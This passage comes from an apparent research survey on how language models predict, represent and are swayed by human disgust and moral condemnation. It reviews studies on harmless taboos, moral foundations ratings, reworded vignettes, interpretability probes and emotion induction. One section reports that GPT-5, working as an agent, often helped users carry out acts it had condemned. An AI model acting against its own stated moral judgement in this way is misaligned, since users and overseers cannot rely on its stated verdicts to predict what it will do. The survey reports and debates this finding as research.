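Harnad, and Bender and Koller, would probably object to the second row. They could accept every rating in these studies and still deny that a system trained only on text means anything by "contamination". Piantadosi and Hill argue that a system that makes the right connections already has part of the meaning. More rating studies are unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about what meaning is.

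A host who wants to know whether the guest will eat the soup can largely ignore the dispute. The host needs a system that makes the right connections without being told to think about disgust. If Jackson's argument is sound, even a perfect version of that system might not know what the guest's disgust feels like. That would matter more to a guest who later described the meal to a chatbot, hoping to find someone who knew the feeling.

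## Can models predict what people condemn as disgusting when nobody is harmed?

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues presented people in Brazil and the United States with stories about harmless taboos, acts that many people condemn although the story says nobody is hurt. In one story, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner, and nobody sees them.

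Predicting whether people will condemn an act is harder than predicting whether they will refuse a bowl of soup out of disgust. Most Americans wouldn't eat a pet dog that had died, but some of them would say that what a family does with its own dog is nobody else's business. A system has to predict when people who would never do something themselves also think it's wrong for others to do it.

### Verdicts without a victim

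Haidt's team asked participants whether each act was wrong, whether it hurt anybody, whether seeing it would bother them, and whether someone should stop or punish the people involved. How much an act bothered people predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was. Well-off students were far more tolerant than poorer participants, so there is no single human verdict on eating the dog for a model to match.

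In later interviews, Haidt and colleagues told American students about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned them at once and then looked for reasons, such as the risk of an unhealthy baby. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students gave up their reasons but kept the verdict, and some admitted that they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

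Haidt concluded that moral judgement mostly starts with quick intuitions and people find the reasons afterwards. Moral foundations theory, which he developed with other psychologists, groups these intuitions by type. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) lists the original five as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (often called sanctity), with liberty added later. Purity concerns conduct that people see as degrading or unclean, so it covers most taboos on harmless acts and much of moral disgust. In American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight all five more evenly.

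As Yu, Yi and colleagues explain in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), the main rival account holds that moral judgements depend largely on perceived harm. Its best-known defenders, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, argue that readers may see harm in stories that their writers consider harmless. A reader may suspect that the dog meat will make the children ill, or that the brother and sister will regret what they did. Gray, Schein and a colleague found in 2014 that people under time pressure saw more victims in supposedly harmless acts, which counts against the idea that people invent victims afterwards as an excuse. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported a year later that many people don't believe the incest story's assurances. Someone who doubts them isn't dumbfounded, because they still have what they consider a good reason for their judgement.

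Haidt's supporters can reply that disgust might produce a quick impression of harm. Researchers could still test the two accounts against each other by changing the story so that a vet has inspected the dog meat and the family has no children. If people condemn the meal because they suspect harm, they should now condemn it less, but these details should make little difference if they condemn it as degrading. A model that matches people's verdicts on the familiar version could have learned either pattern.

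### The dead-dog study

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports an experiment that gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5) stories about harmless taboo acts. The models' verdicts resembled people's but were slightly more lenient, with less condemnation of the acts and less support for stepping in to prevent them than is typical among groups of human participants. As Haidt's team had found in people, the verdicts could be predicted from ratings of how bothersome an act was, but not from ratings of harm.

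The models could have learned this pattern from text, because people who write that an act is revolting often also write that it is wrong. The researchers similarly conclude that the structure of intuitive moral judgement can emerge from language alone.

Harm may also have been a poor predictor because the stories were carefully written to exclude it. If a model accepts that nobody is harmed, it will rate harm low for every story, and a rating that hardly varies can't predict much. The stories are also famous. Psychologists and philosophers have discussed them for three decades, often alongside Haidt's finding about harm, so a model could have learned both the verdicts and the theory from those discussions.

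The models' leniency is hard to interpret because it depends on the comparison group. A model that answered exactly like Haidt's well-off students would seem lenient compared with his other participants.

A second experiment tested GPT-5 as an agent that could take actions for a user. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when a user directly asked it to make one possible. It always refused in a control scenario where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. The researchers see its willingness to help with acts it condemned as a failure to turn moral judgement into action.

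On a more charitable reading, GPT-5 seems to have judged acts by how bothersome they were, but decided whether to refuse based on whether somebody meant harm. People also help with things they find distasteful, as when a shop assistant sells a customer an ugly gift. Whether this difference is a fault depends on whether eating the dog really is wrong, which a survey of people's reactions can't settle.

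### Purity violations in short vignettes

Moral foundations vignettes are short descriptions of someone breaking a moral rule, each written to involve one moral foundation, such as purity or care. A team led by the political scientist Scott Clifford published them in 2015 along with ratings from Americans. In one purity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. In a care vignette, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. The set also includes vignettes in which people break only social norms, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

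In November 2025, Kirgis gave 116 of these vignettes to 21 models from six companies and asked how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). For most models, the score was the average of ten answers. For some, Kirgis could see the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely answers and used them to calculate a weighted average instead. A model that assigned a 10% probability to a rating of 2, 60% to 3 and 30% to 4 would score 3.2.

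Kirgis then subtracted people's average rating for each vignette from the models' ratings and averaged the differences for each foundation. On average, the models rated purity, loyalty and authority violations less severely than people did, and care, fairness and liberty violations more severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. The models still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to people than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

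Kirgis asked models how wrong the act was, rather than how wrong Americans would find it. A low score for a purity violation could therefore be a bad prediction or a different moral judgement, so it doesn't establish that models underestimate how much people mind these violations. Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models tended to be further from the human ratings. A more capable model presumably has more information about what Americans condemn, which makes a different judgement the likelier explanation. Asking each model both questions would be a simple way to check.

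The scores may also reflect how developers train models to handle offensive material. Models that were strict about care tended to be strict about purity too, which moral foundations theory doesn't predict. Kirgis suspects this comes from every company's efforts to prevent toxic output. The frozen chicken story involves sex as well as a purity violation, so a model trained to be wary of sexual content might rate it severely for that reason. Kirgis couldn't identify which stage of training produced the differences, and the human ratings come from a single survey that was already ten years old.

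### Could a model replace human judges?

In 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues suggested that models might sometimes replace human participants in psychology experiments. They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 acts from earlier studies on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. Vaiano explains in *A ética segundo ChatGPT* that the researchers first gave the model people's average ratings for 16 other acts to calibrate its ratings.

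As with ratings of emotion, scores can be wrong even when the correlation is this high. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a test of this by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues. They compared ratings from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again very high, but ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

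The models also reused the same few scores. One gave only 9 different scores to the 60 situations and the other only 16, whereas people's averages took 57 different values. This is a bigger problem than the exaggeration, which a researcher can correct by shrinking the scores to fit people's. Rescaling can't separate two acts that a model scores the same but people judge quite differently.

Grizzard found that models judge bad acts too harshly, while Kirgis found that they are too lenient on purity violations. Both can be true if models exaggerate wrongdoing in general but give purity violations less weight than other wrongs. The two studies also used different models, questions and scales.

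### From "shame" to "shave"

Models could also agree closely with people on well-known examples because those examples were in their training data. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 acts that Dillion's team had used, so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original acts or the reworded ones. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments. The researchers gave the models the same instructions as the people, including a warning that some of the acts might seem bizarre but that the wording was not an error.

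The table shows average ratings for five of the acts, before and after the change.

| Act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| A morgue worker and a pizza on a dead body | eating it there → removing it | −2.82 → −0.44 | −4.00 → −2.52 |
| Setting traps to kill animals | stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
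| Closing the lift before someone can get in | elderly neighbour → elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free prisoners | wrongfully convicted → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more for the original acts, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, while it changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur's training on millions of human responses therefore seems to have done little to make it react as people do.

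Of the acts in the table, the pizza in the morgue is the closest to a harmless taboo, and GPT-4o-mini did better on it than on the beard. Its rating rose by 1.48 points when the worker removed the pizza instead of eating it, while people's rose by 2.38. It also judged the original act more harshly than people did, giving it the lowest possible score all ten times, the opposite of the leniency Kirgis found. This shows that models aren't always lenient about purity, though one example can't show that they handle disgust better than other moral matters.

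Schröder and colleagues explain the results by how models generalise. They expect a model to treat new text like training text with similar wording, whether or not the meaning is similar. If so, a model that condemns a family for eating its dead dog might also condemn them for *heating* their dead dog's old kennel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even GPT-4o-mini distinguished rats from cats despite the similar wording.

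Models may react too little to a change that matters, but they can also make the opposite mistake and react too much to a change in wording alone. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when a rephrased question was logically identical.

### What the defenders can reply

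Dillion's team proposed using models for structured tasks based on scenarios, such as trying out materials before a study, but never recommended replacing people altogether. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the proposal listed limitations including cultural insensitivity and the loss of differences between individuals.

The models in the rewording experiment were also fairly weak. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time, and none of the four was built to reason at length before answering. Newer models may do much better. Changing only the number of milligrams in a passage about a painkiller made Claude Sonnet 4.5's fear vectors more active, so at least some models respond strongly to a small change that greatly affects meaning. This may not carry over to moral ratings, but the experiment would be inexpensive to repeat.

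A third reply is that some participants may have misread the reworded acts. Ratings of these acts varied more from person to person than ratings of most of the originals. People on average also approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection (1.76), which suggests that some of them skimmed the sentence or read it charitably. But this can't explain the results. About 190 people rated each version, so the averages are fairly precise, and a model meant to simulate participants has to match those averages even if some of the answers were confused.

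The strongest reply is that models have predicted some things well. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites research in which models forecast the average effects of treatments across many experiments, and other work in which they approximated particular people's answers after reading interviews with them. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) adds that some models came close to matching the spread of human answers when researchers wrote the prompts carefully, although small changes in formatting could dramatically alter the results.

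Models seem useful for choosing which stories to test, although critics argue that if researchers must check a model against people for every new question, they might as well just ask the people. A researcher with 200 possible taboo stories could use a model to find the 20 most promising and then test those on people. Using the model's answers as the study's results would be much riskier, especially for new stories, which are presumably the ones researchers most want to know about.

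A model can match people's moral verdict and still be wrong about why they reach it. Wu and Dreher gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it. Both people and models rated the doctor's character more highly when the doctor reported the fraud. On a six-point scale, reporting made no difference to people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01), but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor as more hostile for reporting the fraud (+0.66), while the models' hostility ratings showed little or no consistent change.

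This story has a victim and little to do with disgust, but a model could make the same mistake with the dog story. It might correctly predict that people will condemn the family but be wrong about whether they see the family as cruel, greedy or just strange. Anyone helping the family make peace with the neighbours would need to know which.

### Where moral judgement sits inside a model

In work first posted in January 2026, Yu and colleagues looked inside seven models, each before and after post-training, for anything like a purity foundation. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original foundations, along with breaches of ordinary social norms. They used these to find a direction for each foundation, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions.

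In every model, even before post-training, each of the five directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with its moral foundation from the comparison posts. The separation was clearest for purity in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.71 times the typical spread of the scores. The weakest was 0.16 times the spread, so the groups of posts often overlapped heavily.

Adding or subtracting a foundation's direction in a model's activations also changed how much the model agreed with questionnaire statements about that foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, agreement rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. Post-training made the purity direction stand out more in Mistral-7B but less in Qwen2.5-7B.

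Yu and colleagues take the five separate directions as support for the theory that morality has several foundations, and as evidence against reducing it to harm. The directions are reasonable support for the theory as a claim about how models sort moral text, but they don't show that morality can't be reduced to harm, because a model could tell the texts apart by topic. Texts about purity mention sex, bodies and food, while texts about authority mention parents and bosses. Schein and Gray claim that perceived harm explains why people condemn an act, whatever the topic, which is compatible with people being able to distinguish the topics. A better test would be to remove a model's representation of harm and see whether it still condemned the family that ate its dog.

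In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ask what supposedly moral components respond to. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the answer might respond to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally".

To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in good sense, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group contrasted better and worse things or situations rather than anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They showed each pair to 14 models, with and without the word "morally".

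The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, they had already picked out ten heads that strongly affected moral answers, and they wanted to know whether these heads mattered more for moral pairs than for other pairs. To test a head, they ran the model on both versions of a pair, copied the head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed.

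Raw effects would be misleading because nearly every head has a larger effect on moral prompts. Suppose all the heads together move the answer by 10 points on a moral pair and by 5 on a pair about manners, and the ten chosen heads account for 4 and 2 of those points. The ten heads have twice the effect on the moral pair, but their share is 40% in both cases, so they don't specialise in morality. The actual shares were also similar. With the word "morally" present, the ten heads' share for moral pairs was 1.00 times their share for the other kinds of conduct, and without it 0.90 times.

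These models therefore use the same components to judge theft, rudeness and recklessness. On 400 ordinary moral scenarios from an established ethics benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. Liga and colleagues also examined features, simpler patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally" and much less to the act.

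The models could still identify the kind of standard involved. When asked to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human checkers 81% to 92% of the time. But this information contributed little to the verdict. The researchers removed or replaced the direction that carried it in eight smaller models, and in seven of them the preference for the better act in a moral pair weakened by only 2% to 11%.

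This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings, because a model can represent purity and authority as different subjects and still use one general process to decide whether an act is bad. However, Liga and colleagues' moral pairs differed in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, and none differed in purity. Nobody has shown that purity uses the same process, though it would be surprising if it needed its own when manners and taste don't. Adding pairs such as burying or eating a dead pet would test this.

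### Predicting condemnation and endorsing it

The family might ask a chatbot whether the neighbours would be horrified to learn about the dinner, and whether the family did anything wrong. A system that predicts people's reactions perfectly can answer the first question, but philosophers disagree about how much its predictions help with the second.

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, defended trusting disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a well-known 1997 essay against human cloning. He argued that in important cases repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Few people can give an adequate argument for their horror at incest or cannibalism, but Kass denied that this makes the horror suspect. On this view, the dumbfounded students recognised a serious violation but couldn't explain it to the interviewer.

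Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. If some revulsions are wise and others are prejudices, people need a way to tell them apart, and the feeling alone doesn't provide one.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the opposing case in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). Nussbaum argues that disgust rests on ideas of contamination that often have little to do with real danger, and on a wish to deny that humans are vulnerable animals. Societies have repeatedly projected disgust onto groups such as Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste, treating them as if they were slimy or polluted. Nussbaum thinks anger at a wrong is different because it involves a claim that somebody was harmed, which others can examine and dispute. Nussbaum would let the law protect people from a neighbour's stinking sewage, but not ban a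 harmless act because the thought of it disgusts others.

A defender of Kass could point out that anger has also long led people to persecute the innocent, and that the Chicago students who described disgusting events mostly named cruelty and racism. Nussbaum can accept both points. An angry accusation can at least be tested against evidence, and people can condemn cruelty and racism without relying on disgust because both have victims.

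*Token and taboo* gives the example of America in 1850, where it would have been taboo to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A model trained on the writing of that time might have predicted the public's disgust very accurately. If its developers had also trained it to share the public's verdicts, that accuracy would have made its own judgements consistently bigoted.

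Agreement with a survey therefore can't show that a model has good moral judgement. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which differs from knowing what most people would say. This distinction also affects how one might view GPT-5's willingness to help with acts it had condemned. Someone who agrees with Kass could see a system that recognised a violation and ignored it, while someone persuaded by Nussbaum might approve of the help and wonder why the system had condemned the acts at all.

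## Does inducing disgust in a model change its judgements?

Kass and Nussbaum disagree about whether disgust should influence moral verdicts. Psychologists have tested whether it does, most famously with hypnosis. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized highly suggestible people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants later condemned wrongdoing more harshly in stories that contained their word. Some even found fault with a student council member who picks discussion topics to interest both students and professors, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something.

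Other researchers tried foul smells, bitter drinks, dirty desks and unpleasant film clips, with mixed results. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies and found that disgust unrelated to the act being judged made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. That is less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale if ratings of an act have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The effect disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Haidt and other defenders replied that the effect depends on conditions, such as how closely people attend to their own bodies, so an average could hide it. The effect was largest when the disgust came from a taste or smell, which a language model can't experience.

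A strong effect in a model is therefore hard to interpret. The claim that disgust makes moral verdicts harsher has been in textbooks and popular articles for years, so it probably appears many times in a model's training data. A model that becomes much harsher when told to feel disgusted may be repeating that claim. A model that accurately predicted human judgements would change its verdicts very little.

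### Telling a model to feel disgust, and steering it

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of inducing emotions in several small and medium-sized models, mainly Qwen3-4B. One was to prompt the model to pretend to be a person feeling the emotion. The other was to steer it with emotion vectors derived from Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion.

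For the moral test, the models read short stories about harm, unfairness and impurity, including six from the hypnosis experiment and a version of the dead-dog story. The models rated their agreement with five statements about each story from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and those for harm and bad consequences into a harm score.

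Both methods of inducing disgust raised condemnation. The stories that a model rated as more harmful were still the ones it condemned most, especially in models that reason at length before answering. This fits the theory, which Schein and Gray defend, that disgust leads to condemnation by making acts seem more harmful. But it would also fit a simpler process in which disgust raises every condemnation score by the same amount. For example, if three stories have harm scores of 1, 3 and 5 and condemnation scores of 2, 3 and 4, adding one point to each condemnation score leaves harm and condemnation perfectly correlated, although disgust hasn't changed how harmful anything seems. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the harm scores also rise, and whether that rise accounts for the extra condemnation.

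The test also can't show that disgust in particular was responsible, because the researchers compared condemnation under disgust only with condemnation under no emotion. Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend more severe punishments in a separate set of legal cases, so any hostile or unpleasant emotion might have had a similar effect.

The two methods led to different reasoning. When told to feel afraid, a model would typically note that the user wanted it to act afraid, work out what a frightened person would do, and answer accordingly. A steered model wrote more as though it *were* afraid. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". The difference also affected the models' choices. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to be even mildly afraid, however good the odds. Steering it toward fear made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often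 as the expected winnings rose.

The first method therefore seems more likely to produce a caricature based on what the model has read about emotions. But strong steering can confuse a model, as it did with Claude. When a larger Qwen model under strong fear steering was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it wrote that it was shaking and came to treat the question as asking which option was worse.

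Another of the experiments tests disgust more specifically. Earlier research had found that disgusted people offer less than people in a neutral mood when buying an object and accept less when selling it, as if they wanted nothing more to do with it. Sad people also accept less when selling, but they offer more when buying. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell things like a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. The table shows its average answers.

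| Condition | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Told to feel disgust | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steered toward disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |
| Told to feel sad | $4.45 | $7.44 |
| Steered toward sadness | $5.21 | $9.95 |

Telling the model to feel disgust lowered both prices, as disgust reportedly does in people. Steering it toward disgust instead raised the buying price by $2.25. That is the direction expected from sadness, and steering toward sadness raised the price by a similar amount, $2.06. The "disgust" vector may therefore have represented something less specific than disgust, such as general distress.

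The prompt didn't work for sadness, where the buying price fell slightly instead of rising. This counts against the explanation that it worked elsewhere because the model had learned the research findings. The prices are also weak evidence about emotion in general. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, but Qwen3-4B's selling price was lower than its buying price even with no emotion induced. Tak and colleagues treat the effects of emotion on prices as secondary for this reason.

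The researchers do suspect that the models learned one result from published research. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Disgusted people reportedly reject more unfair offers, and so did most of the models under induced disgust. The researchers note that the game is widely studied and that the training data probably covers how emotions affect play. The hypnosis stories may also be widely studied and well covered in that data.

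### A mood or a clue?

Suppose a juror smells a blocked drain on the way to court. The smell is not evidence about the defendant, so if it makes the juror's verdict harsher, the juror's mood has affected the verdict. Now suppose a witness says that the defendant looked disgusted while signing a cheque. The jury may reasonably ask what the defendant knew about the cheque. The defendant's disgust is evidence, and it can change the verdict without any juror feeling disgusted.

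This distinction is important for interpreting an experiment that Saim and Jiang ran on seven models in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026). They took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion added. For example, one narrator cuts their teenage daughter off from the internet, either "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". The prompt didn't allow GPT-5.1 to give a reason for the emotion. The seven models then rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

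The researchers also used claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For instance, it is reasonable to expect one's boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. They added the same emotions to all four claims in a group. A model's ordering reversed if, for example, it normally rated the reasonable claims 5.5 on average and the unreasonable ones 3, but rated them 4 and 4.5 after the researchers added an emotion.

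The table shows shifts for the Reddit situations and reversals for the claims about what people deserve. The spread is the standard deviation of the shifts under negative emotions.

| Model | Shift, positive emotions | Shift, negative emotions | Spread, negative emotions | Orderings reversed, negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 1.64 | 19% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 1.75 | 4% |
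| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 2.29 | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 1.12 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 1.35 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 1.10 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.79 | 3% |

The most striking figure, 20% of orderings reversed, comes from one of the two smallest models; for GPT-5.1 it was only 3%. The measure also counts every reversal, including those where the emotion corrected a wrong ranking.

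Larger models' ratings shifted less on average, but the emotion could still affect individual ratings. Qwen-3-30B's average shift under negative emotions was close to zero, but its shifts varied slightly more than the smaller Qwen model's, so many of its ratings must have risen while others fell.

Disgust lowered ratings fairly consistently. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating of the unreasonable claims by 1.38 points, several times the effect that Landy and Goodwin's average would suggest for people. Negative emotions lowered ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, perhaps because the latter were already near the bottom of the scale.

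Saim and Jiang asked four people to rate 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four gave higher ratings with positive emotions and lower ones with negative emotions, as most of the models did. Disgust had no consistent effect. The researchers conclude that people don't share the models' pattern. Four raters are too few to establish this, particularly for disgust, because each person saw only around 17 situations involving it if the six negative emotions came up about equally often.

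The experiment was about the narrator's emotions, so it resembles the witness's report more than the drain. Saim and Jiang intended the emotions to be unconnected to the act, and they relate their results to the theory that people use their own feelings as information when they judge things. But "Feeling disgust, I..." describes the narrator's feelings, not the judge's. It suggests that the narrator is disgusted by something in the situation, perhaps the other person or the act itself. One of the four templates, "Out of [emotion]", even makes the emotion the motive. Someone who disowns their foster parents out of disgust has a different reason from someone who does so out of fear, and a thoughtful reader might well judge them differently.

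The results for remorse and relief also suggest that the models treated emotions as evidence about the narrator. Remorse generally raised the models' ratings, and it raised those of all four human raters. Remorse is unpleasant, so it should have lowered the models' ratings if unpleasant feelings simply put them in a harsher mood. Relief is pleasant but lowered many models' ratings. The researchers suggest that remorse shows the narrator recognises having done wrong, while relief may imply that the narrator expected trouble.

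The instructions may have made the effect larger. The models had to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability and write a sentence comparing the new version with the original. This could easily imply that the emotion should make a difference.

A small change to the wording would help to separate the two explanations. If the narrator says "Disgusted by the smell from the drains, I cut my daughter off from the internet", the disgust is no longer evidence about the daughter or the decision. The ratings should then return almost to normal if the models had been using disgust as evidence, but stay low if the word "disgusted" is enough to make the models harsher.

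### Foul smells and irrelevant stories

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came closer to testing the blocked-drain case. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures from sets that psychologists use to arouse emotions, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative items. The negative items included a story about a foul smell and a picture of garbage. The researchers removed anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it might excuse someone from their usual duties.

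In the first test, the model read a story about something that happened to "you", followed by the word "Later" and a moral choice. In the clear-cut cases, one option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, was plainly better. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the better option as a share of the total probability it gave to both.

After a negative story, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the better option in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Much of this drop was not due to the story's unpleasantness, since neutral and positive stories also lowered the probability. Compared with neutral stories, the largest effect of negative stories on any model was a little over 10 points. A small model may just process a question less well when an unrelated story comes before it.

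Other tests asked the models to judge other people. Negative stories made Qwen3-4B over 20 points more likely to call everyday actions wrong than no story did, and over 15 points more likely than a neutral story did. On longer dilemmas from Reddit, negative stories made Gemma-3-4B about 4 points more likely than neutral ones did to say that everyone involved had behaved badly. They did not significantly change how GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, judged other people, but they did make its own choices slightly worse in the clear-cut cases.

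These results are better evidence of something like a mood than the Reddit narrators' emotions are, because a foul smell in one story doesn't explain a stranger's conduct in another. The effects on choices and judgements also resemble those of a bad mood in people, who may be less helpful and judge others more severely.

Even so, the models may have been using the stories as evidence. When the researchers let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it wrote that "you" might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, and that this could influence the decision. It was predicting what a person in that situation would be *likely* to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that models often frame moral choices this way, which would explain why a bad experience leads to a worse choice. Judgements about other people are harder to explain this way, unless the model was playing the part of a judge who had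 just had the experience.

Letting models reason reduced the effect in the clear-cut cases but didn't remove it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't help consistently and made some more sensitive. Larger models were not reliably less affected than smaller ones in the same family, so it is risky to generalise from Saim and Jiang's finding about size.

Pictures had much weaker effects. The largest reduction from negative pictures, compared with neutral ones, was 1.56 points, in Gemma-3-4B's choices between two questionable options. Pictures are closer to the foul smells and dirty rooms of the human experiments, since they show something disgusting without describing anyone's reaction. However, the experiment wasn't designed to study disgust in particular, and its negative material was unpleasant in various ways. Researchers would need equally unpleasant stories about fear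 or sadness to tell whether disgust has its own effect.

### Asking a model how disgusted it is

In human experiments, researchers often check that an induction has worked by asking participants how they feel. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues did the same with six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. They used standardised prompts to induce seven states, from disgust to stress, according to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026). The disgust prompts referred to bodily fluids, spoiled food or symptoms of infection, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Mimic Human Emotions And Calm Down With Mindfulness, Study Reveals* (2026). The researchers were therefore trying to induce core disgust, not moral disgust.

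WBRZ's *FRIDAY HEALTH REPORT* (2026) notes that most of the models then rated the induced state higher on a scale from 0 to 100. Wekenborg told Nautilus that the changes were specific to the induced state. For instance, a prompt designed to induce sadness raised a model's ratings of sadness but not of disgust or anger. The larger models generally responded more strongly than the smaller ones.

The researchers next gave the models a breathing exercise, using the instructions psychologists give to people. The ratings fell much more than they did after a neutral task. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), points out that dissgust, sadness and anger still remained above their original levels. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language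 models*, had already found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises partly reduced it.

A model doesn't breathe, so any effect of the exercise must have come through the text. People who describe doing a breathing exercise usually go on to say they feel calmer, and a model that continues the text plausibly will do the same. The ratings may have risen initially for a similar reason, since someone who has just described spoiled food and infected wounds would probably report feeling disgusted.

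People often ask whether a model might recognise the design of the experiment and give the answers the researchers seem to want. In the Nautilus interview, Wekenborg said that this could be the case and that nobody knows, but that the prompts do change the output. Human participants also guess what experiments are about, but most have read less psychology than a language model has been trained on. The researchers also used GPT-4 to help draft the prompts, which may have made them especially recognisable to GPT-4o.

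Higher ratings of disgust don't show that a model would also judge a thief more harshly. A change in how the model performs some other task would be better evidence of an effect beyond the ratings. The researchers found such a change after inducing sadness, when a model completed ambiguous sentences more negatively. Aceituno notes that they tested this in only one model, and that five runs per condition are too few to support some of the more striking percentages.

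### The dispute over functional emotions

The experiments on induced disgust are relevant to whether models have functional emotions, because a state that works like an emotion should affect more than the model's answers to questions about emotion.

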